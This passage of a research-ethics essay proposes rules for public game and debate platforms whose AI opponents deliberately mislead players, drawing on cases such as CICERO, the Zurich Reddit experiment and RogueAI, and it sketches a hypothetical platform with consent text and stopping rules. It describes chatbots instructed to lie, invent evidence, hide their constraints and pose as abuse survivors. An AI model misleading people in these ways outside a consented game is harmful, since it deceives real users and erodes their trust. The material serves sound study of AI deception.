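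More exposure does not always mean a larger effect, either, as Kalla's eight weeks of quiet nudging showed. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how harm varies with exposure. Doctors can find out how a drug's harm varies with dose by starting with a tiny dose and raising it in steps. An investigator could do the same by giving the first 20 people a two-message chat and a full correction, checking on them a week later, and lengthening the chat only if they had recovered.

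Investigators also need more people to detect the smaller effect of a smaller dose, a drawback that the medical comparison can hide. Suppose that opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20. An investigator then needs about 63 people in each group to detect a 10-point shift, and about 250 to detect a 5-point shift. The stronger chatbot moves its group by a total of about 630 points (63 times 10), and the weaker one by about 1,250 (250 times 5). Halving the dose therefore doubles the total persuasion and spreads it over four times as many people.

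The weaker chatbot is safer if the danger is that a few people become certain of something false, but worse if the wrong is misleading someone at all, because it misleads 250 people instead of 63. For a belief that could lead someone to refuse a vaccine, the weaker chatbot is probably the better choice, provided everyone gets a correction.

The comparison is also weak in other ways. Doctors can measure out a virus, but a chatbot writes something new in response to each participant, so two people who receive the same number of messages may receive very different doses. Doctors usually choose infections they know how to treat, whereas corrective debriefing leaves some people misled. Volunteers can stay in a clinic until they are no longer infectious, while an online participant goes straight back to her group chats, where she could repeat what the chatbot told her.

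The largest difference concerns consent. Medical researchers may expose volunteers to harm only after a full explanation, which a study of deception often cannot give. Telling volunteers in a malaria trial that they will be infected does not prevent the infection, but telling people exactly which false claim a chatbot will make will probably prevent them from believing it.

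## Guidance for public platforms, derived from the cases

Most people who run a public game or debate site with an AI opponent have no ethics committee to consult, and the law leaves them considerable freedom. They can still learn from earlier cases.

| Case | What people knew | What the operators hid | Did they have to hide it? | What people learned afterwards | What happened to their data | Known harm |
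|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO | The website took part in AI research | An AI was playing in their league | Only to see whether unsuspecting players would notice | An AI had played, weeks later for some | The team asked permission to publish conversations | Lost time, perhaps some places in a ranking |
| "Human or Not?" | The partner might be a bot | Which partners were bots | Yes, for two minutes | A running tally of correct guesses | The team analysed it, and the paper mentions no consent | None known |
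| Zurich experiment | Nothing | The experiment, the AI, the false identities and the profiling | Not the identities or the profiling | A notice on the forum | The team built profiles without permission | Anger, weaker trust, weeks of unpaid work for moderators |
| Conspiracy chatbot | It was an AI and might be inaccurate | It had orders to take a side and could invent evidence | A general warning was possible | A correction of its claims | Used in the study | Some people may have stayed misled |
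| Quiz with Claude | The partner could be a person or an AI and might not help | Which it was, and which answer it wanted | Yes for the answer | The partner's identity and most of the answers | Used in the study | A lower chance of a bonus for some |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | It was an AI, and the consent form was incomplete | The adviser's aim | A general warning was possible | The adviser's aim | In some conditions the AI used profiles to steer people | Unknown |
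| RogueAI | One of two chatbots might lie | Which one | Yes, until the player chose | The liar's identity and the full transcript | Saved without identifying details, and the paper mentions no consent | None known |
| So Long Sucker | The opponents were AIs in a game of betrayal | Somebody would study their messages | No | Nothing, as far as the published account shows | Analysed despite a promise that it would stay local | Probably slight |

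RogueAI, "Human or Not?" and the quiz are the easiest to defend, because people had some warning about their opponent before they started and the operators mainly hid facts that would have given away the answer. CICERO's team and the Zurich researchers hid the AI itself, so people could not choose whether to face it. The conspiracy chatbot and the adviser with a hidden motive fall in between, because participants knew they were talking with an AI but not that somebody had given it a goal.

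Games that warned players their opponents might lie were not always open about data. The three public games gave players warnings about their opponents but handled conversations less carefully than CICERO's team, which did not tell players that one of their opponents was an AI.

The rules below are inferences from these cases, and no professional body has adopted them as a set. Existing codes for AI research only partly support them. The NeurIPS conference asks authors whether others could use their methods for fraud or impersonation, but its code of ethics has no rule about authors deceiving their own participants. The Association for Computing Machinery's publications policy (ACM (2021)) requires researchers to obtain informed consent and minimise harm, but does not mention deception or debriefing. McKee goes further, advising AI researchers to avoid deception if possible and to have a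 convincing reason for any that remains.

### Say beforehand that the opponent may be an AI and may lie

This notice belongs on the screen where the game starts. CICERO's opponents had only a general statement elsewhere on the website. The quiz shows that one honest sentence is enough for researchers to compare people with machines, but its warning that a partner might not be helpful was too mild, and a platform should use the word "lie". If all its opponents are AIs, it should say so instead of hinting that some may be people.

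McKee adds that people should be told about the AI because many may not want to support the development of new AI systems. Someone could therefore object to even a harmless game because of who benefits from it, so the notice should name the organisation that will use the results. The University of Arizona tells investigators not to deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part.

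Prolific lets investigators present an AI as another participant, but its volunteers, unlike visitors to a public website, have said in advance that they are comfortable with deceptive studies.

### Keep the lies inside the game

An opponent may lie about events in the game, such as where it was on the night of the theft, but neither it nor the operators may lie about what the player can win or lose, whether the game could harm her, who will keep her messages, or whether she can leave. So Long Sucker's promise about data broke this rule, probably by accident.

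Prolific lets researchers tell participants that they will receive a bonus when they won't, or that it will go to charity when it won't, provided that the researchers put this right in the debriefing. A public platform should be stricter because it wants the same people to return. A player who has caught the operators lying about a prize has no reason to believe their privacy notice. Economists make the same argument about deceiving subject pools.

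The rule is harder to enforce on a chatbot that improvises. Candussio and colleagues instructed both chatbot suspects to treat any text from the detective as a question to answer, and never to mention their constraints. This makes it harder for players to trick the liar into confessing. But if a player had asked who would read the conversation, the chatbot would have answered as a suspect trying to avoid being shut off.

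Such questions need an answer from outside the character. A panel beside the chat can show the rules, the privacy notice and a button for leaving, and software can interrupt the game when a player seems distressed or asks about her data. RogueAI already had a similar feature for a different purpose. On request, a separate model suggested questions for the player to ask, without giving any information about which chatbot was the liar.

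### Ask separately about playing, research and publication

A player may agree to play and to let researchers study her answers, but not to let strangers read them. Operators should ask for consent to play and to research before the game, and for consent to publication afterwards, when she knows how the AI fooled her. CICERO's team also asked about publication after the game. Anyone who refuses research or publication should get the same game as everyone else.

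NeurIPS partly supports this rule. Authors who create a dataset about real people should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. A platform with a start screen can ask there, so it would rarely have grounds for not asking.

Sen and colleagues discuss a looser option, broad consent, in which people agree in advance to many kinds of research without hearing about each study. This is convenient for a site that keeps changing its games, but it can be as vague as webDiplomacy's notice. Operators who use broad consent should at least list the studies on a public page and let people leave the scheme.

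Players need a deadline for withdrawal that they can understand. McKee recommends that consent forms explain when investigators will no longer be able to find and remove a person's data. For published conversations, the deadline is the day of publication.

If operators ask late for permission to publish, people who feel foolish will probably refuse, so the published conversations will come from an unusually confident group. Operators can measure this bias by comparing the ratings of people who agreed to publication with those of everyone who agreed to research.

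### Ban false witnesses and guesses about private traits

An opponent on a debate site should never claim to have survived abuse, treated patients or served in a war. The Zurich accounts made several claims of this kind. An "AI" label makes such stories less believable, but they are still an unfair way to argue about real policies. Openly fictional characters are different, so a detective game may include a doctor who lies about a murder.

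Operators need to write this ban down and use software to search the chatbot's messages for claims of personal experience or professional training before players see them. They cannot enforce the ban with a general instruction to behave ethically. The Zurich team checked every comment, and one in which the chatbot posed as a survivor still got through.

The chatbot should also not guess a player's politics, religion, health, ethnicity or sexuality. Such guesses added almost nothing to the Zurich comments' success. A platform that wants to study personalised arguments can ask players for these details and explain that their opponent will use them. The NeurIPS and ACM codes have no specific rule against either practice, although under both, researchers should protect participants' privacy.

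### Leave out children and dangerous topics

Operators should limit these games to adults unless an ethics committee has approved a version for children. None of the three public games is known to have checked players' ages. A school could reasonably run a detective game with parents' consent and a teacher in the room, but children playing on a public website would not have that supervision.

Operators should ask players their age. Because players can easily lie, operators should also choose material that would do little harm to a twelve-year-old who did. Asking for passports instead would be worse, because operators would then hold thousands of identity documents for the sake of a short game.

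An age limit doesn't protect every vulnerable person. Sen and colleagues advise researchers to look for circumstances that make people vulnerable instead of treating certain groups as inherently vulnerable. A healthy adult who is in debt this month may be an easy target for a chatbot that praises a risky investment. Restricting which topics the chatbot can argue about therefore probably prevents more harm than restricting who can play.

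Operators can judge a topic by asking what someone might do the next day if they believed the lie and never saw the correction. By that test, a public platform should exclude medical treatment, self-harm, personal finance, voting procedures, forthcoming elections, and accusations against real people or religious and ethnic groups. The vaccine experiment by Clayton and colleagues supports this caution, since a standard debriefing may not have reduced hesitancy at all.

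The platform will learn less about the subjects that matter most, because a chatbot's skill at defending myths about Napoleon is only a rough guide to what it could do in an election. Researchers who need to study elections or vaccines should run a smaller experiment, with an ethics committee and participants they can contact afterwards.

### Correct lies during play and on the way out

An explanation at the end of So Long Sucker would not have reached players in most sessions. Operators should therefore use short rounds, correct the opponent's claims after each one, and show the same correction to anyone who presses the button to leave. Correcting every message as it appears would reveal the opponent's deception during play. In a long game, operators can give the correction when an alliance ends or a player is knocked out.

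McKee would have researchers debrief participants as soon as data collection is complete, but on a website that stays open indefinitely, that could never happen. Prolific's advice to show an explanation on screen immediately after the deceptive part suits this setting better. Sen and colleagues list fact-checking tools among the protections researchers can provide during a study, and note that guidelines for internet research acknowledge how hard it is to debrief people in large or anonymous studies. That difficulty is a reason to correct the deception early, while the player is still there.

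Some players will quit in the middle of a round and never come back. The platform can't send a correction to those who gave no address, so the choice of topic is their only protection.

### Give an outsider the power to stop the game

The Zurich committee had doubts about the experiment but could only give advice. Before launch, a platform's operators should agree in writing that an independent reviewer may refuse or suspend the game. The reviewer should see the model's instructions and a sample of real conversations as well as the consent form.

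NeurIPS sets a lower standard. Authors whose institution has no formal process may use an equivalent informal one, for instance with their peers. For a hobbyist, this could mean asking a few friends. McKee wants paid reviewers from outside the team who have no financial interest in the results, including scientific experts, community representatives and people who know research ethics. A small site could meet most of McKee's standard by paying three outsiders for a few days' work.

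Publishers can punish researchers who ignore ethical standards. Where local rules require ethics approval, ACM can demand proof of it, even after publication. Its penalties include a public note of concern and retraction. *ACM Publication Policies*, from the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2027, repeats the threat of retraction. But these penalties don't protect players on a site whose operators never submit a paper.

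Players also need someone to complain to. McKee thinks researchers should stay available while an online study runs, as they would in a laboratory. Complaints should go to the independent reviewer as well as the operators, because the operators may be reluctant to hear them.

A platform that wants to run its game inside another community should first ask that community's moderators, as Sen and colleagues recommend for studies without individual consent. Some communities already have their own terms. For example, r/AskHistorians, a history forum on Reddit, has a policy for researchers, which the Coalition for Independent Technology Research lists among its resources.

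### When hiding the AI could still be justified

To test whether people confide more in a chatbot when they believe it is a person, a psychologist needs some participants to hold that false belief. McKee gives a similar example of a good reason for deception, research on "dishonest anthropomorphism", in which a machine appears more human than it is.

Only the reasons psychologists accept for deception can justify such a study. The psychologist would have to show that the answer is valuable and that she could not get it by telling participants the odds of meeting an AI, preferably by testing that approach in a pilot. She should recruit adults who have agreed to some deception, use a harmless topic and reveal the truth as soon as the conversation ends. Economists would still object if she told participants that their partner was human, however useful the result.

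Texas A&M University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure Guidance* (2024) allows reviewers to approve the use of a participant's general advance agreement to be misled only for harmless interventions that qualify for the federal exemption.

Even a justified study of this kind should be run as a separate experiment with its own volunteers, not on a public game site. Visitors to the site rely on the start screen to know whom they may play against, and one exception would make that screen untrustworthy for everyone.

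### Whether warnings spoil the measurement

The main scientific objection to these rules is that warned people are on their guard, so a platform that warns them will underestimate how dangerous a model is. There is good evidence for this. The short notice that Orchinik and Rand tested reduced the change in people's attitudes by between a quarter and a half, depending on the calculation.

Researchers can still measure an effect that a warning has weakened if they recruit more people. They need about 1.8 times as many if the warning removes a quarter of the effect, and four times as many if it removes half. A popular website can find them more easily than a laboratory can. Even RogueAI's players, who were looking for a liar, did only slightly better than chance.

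Many platforms mainly want to compare models. The ranking will stay the same if the warning weakens every model's effect by the same proportion, but nobody appears to have tested whether it does. A model that relies on crude fabrications may lose a larger share of its effect on wary players than one that relies on selective facts.

The objection remains sound for covert persuasion. Swindlers give no warning, and a game whose players expect deception cannot show how people respond when they suspect nothing. The operators should therefore describe their scores as measures of how well a model misleads people who know it may lie. Researchers who need to know how well it misleads unsuspecting people can try to measure that in a small, reviewed experiment instead of deceiving every visitor to a website.

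### Tall Tales, an invented platform

A hypothetical charity wants to rank four language models by how well they make adults believe false statements. Its website, Tall Tales, uses statements about history, science and geography. In each round, a player rates two statements from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). One is true and the other false, and the software chooses at random which one the chatbot will defend for five minutes. The player then rates both again.

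The charity leaves out anything about health, money, elections or living people. It pays three outside reviewers, including a regular player of online quizzes, and gives them the password that switches the game off. The start screen could read:

> You are about to chat with an AI for five minutes. It will try to convince you of a statement, which may be false. It may lie and make up evidence, but only in the chat. The rules, your score and this notice are true.
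>
> The AI receives no information about you except what you type, so please leave out private details. There are no prizes. You can leave at any time by pressing the red button, which will also show you the correct answer.
>
> Halden AI runs the chatbot and will receive your messages. Tall Tales will use them to run your game and correct the AI's claims, then delete them unless you agree to research.
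>
> ☐ I am 18 or over and want to play.
>
> ☐ Optional: researchers at Marlow University may study my ratings and messages to learn how AI misleads people, and may email me once, a week from now. For 30 days, I can have my data deleted.

Both boxes start unticked. The charity must also check that Halden AI's contract matches the notice, because a promise to delete messages is worth little if the company keeps its own copy.

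Suppose the chatbot defends the statement that Napoleon was unusually short. After the round, or when the player presses the red button, she reads:

> The statement was false. Napoleon was about 1.68 metres tall, roughly average for a Frenchman of his time. We told the AI to defend the statement because we want to know how well it can mislead people. It made up the claim that his tailor recorded a height of 1.55 metres. It also said that British cartoonists drew him as tiny, which is true but isn't evidence of his height. You rated the statement 40 before the chat and 65 after it. People sometimes go on believing a claim after learning that the evidence was invented, because they have thought of reasons of their own. Do you still have reasons of your own to believe this one? How likely do you think it is now? You can delete your data here. You can use the blue button to talk to somebody about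 the game, make a complaint or reach our outside reviewers.

A person writes the answer about Napoleon's height in advance. Software compares the chatbot's other claims with reliable sources, and staff check a sample of the results. The remark about cartoons probably helped to persuade her, but a list of false claims would have left it out.

The text also meets the minimum requirements in Northern Illinois University's *Research Deception Guidelines*. Investigators must explain the study's real nature and the reasons for and extent of the deception, clear up misconceptions, and offer to withdraw the person's data. Participants who receive a written debriefing must also have a chance to discuss the study afterwards, so someone has to respond when a participant presses the blue button.

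Only then does the charity ask about publication:

> May we publish this conversation with names and places removed? Someone who knows you might still recognise you. You can change your mind for 14 days. After that, we cannot recall copies that other people have made.

### When Tall Tales has to stop

The charity also needs to decide in advance how much lasting harm would make it pause the game. A week after their first round, players who agreed to the email rate both statements again. Players whose chatbot defended the false statement form the misled group. Players whose chatbot defended the true one form the comparison group, because they rated the false statement without hearing a case for it. Everyone receives both correct answers after this last rating.

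The charity decides that it wants to detect a lasting shift of 2 points. This sounds trivial, but an average of 2 points could mean that one person in twenty has become 40 points more confident in something false. If the standard deviation is 20 points, close to the 21 estimated for the conspiracy study, the usual formula gives

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 2² ≈ 1,570

people in each group. This gives the charity an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

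Many players will not answer the email. About 37 per cent of the people in Greene and Murphy's original study took part in the follow-up. At that rate the charity would have misled about 4,300 players before it could carry out the full check. It therefore needs earlier checks for larger effects:

| Follow-up answers in each group | Players misled by then | Lasting shift it would probably detect | Measured difference that pauses the game |
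|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | About 170 | 10 points | 7.0 points |
| 250 | About 680 | 5 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,570 | About 4,300 | 2 points | 1.4 points |

The charity recruits players in batches and waits for each check before admitting the next batch, since otherwise thousands more people could play during the week's delay. The game pauses only if the misled group believes the false statement more than the comparison group does, after adjusting for each group's initial belief.

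Because averages can hide people who remain badly misled, the final check also counts everyone whose belief is at least 20 points above its starting level. If 5 per cent of the comparison group has risen that far, the game would pause when the share in the misled group reached about 6.5 per cent. Each of the four tests has a 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so the risk of a needless pause is at most 10 per cent, which is reasonable for a game about Napoleon's height.

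Passing the last check does not prove the game is harmless. If the measured difference is 1 point, the true difference could still be above 2. The charity can rule out a 2-point shift with the usual confidence only if the measured difference is below about 0.6. If the game does no lasting harm, there is an 80 per cent chance of getting a result that low. People who answer the email may also be more careful than those who don't, so the charity should compare the ratings both groups gave on leaving the game.

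The charity should switch a model off the same day, without waiting for statistical evidence, if the model invents an abuse survivor or gives medical advice, if players' messages leak, or if someone is reported to have acted on one of the model's lies. The outside reviewers then decide whether the model may return. If a check shows lasting harm, the charity sends a second correction to every misled player it can reach before it tries a shorter chat or a clearer debriefing.
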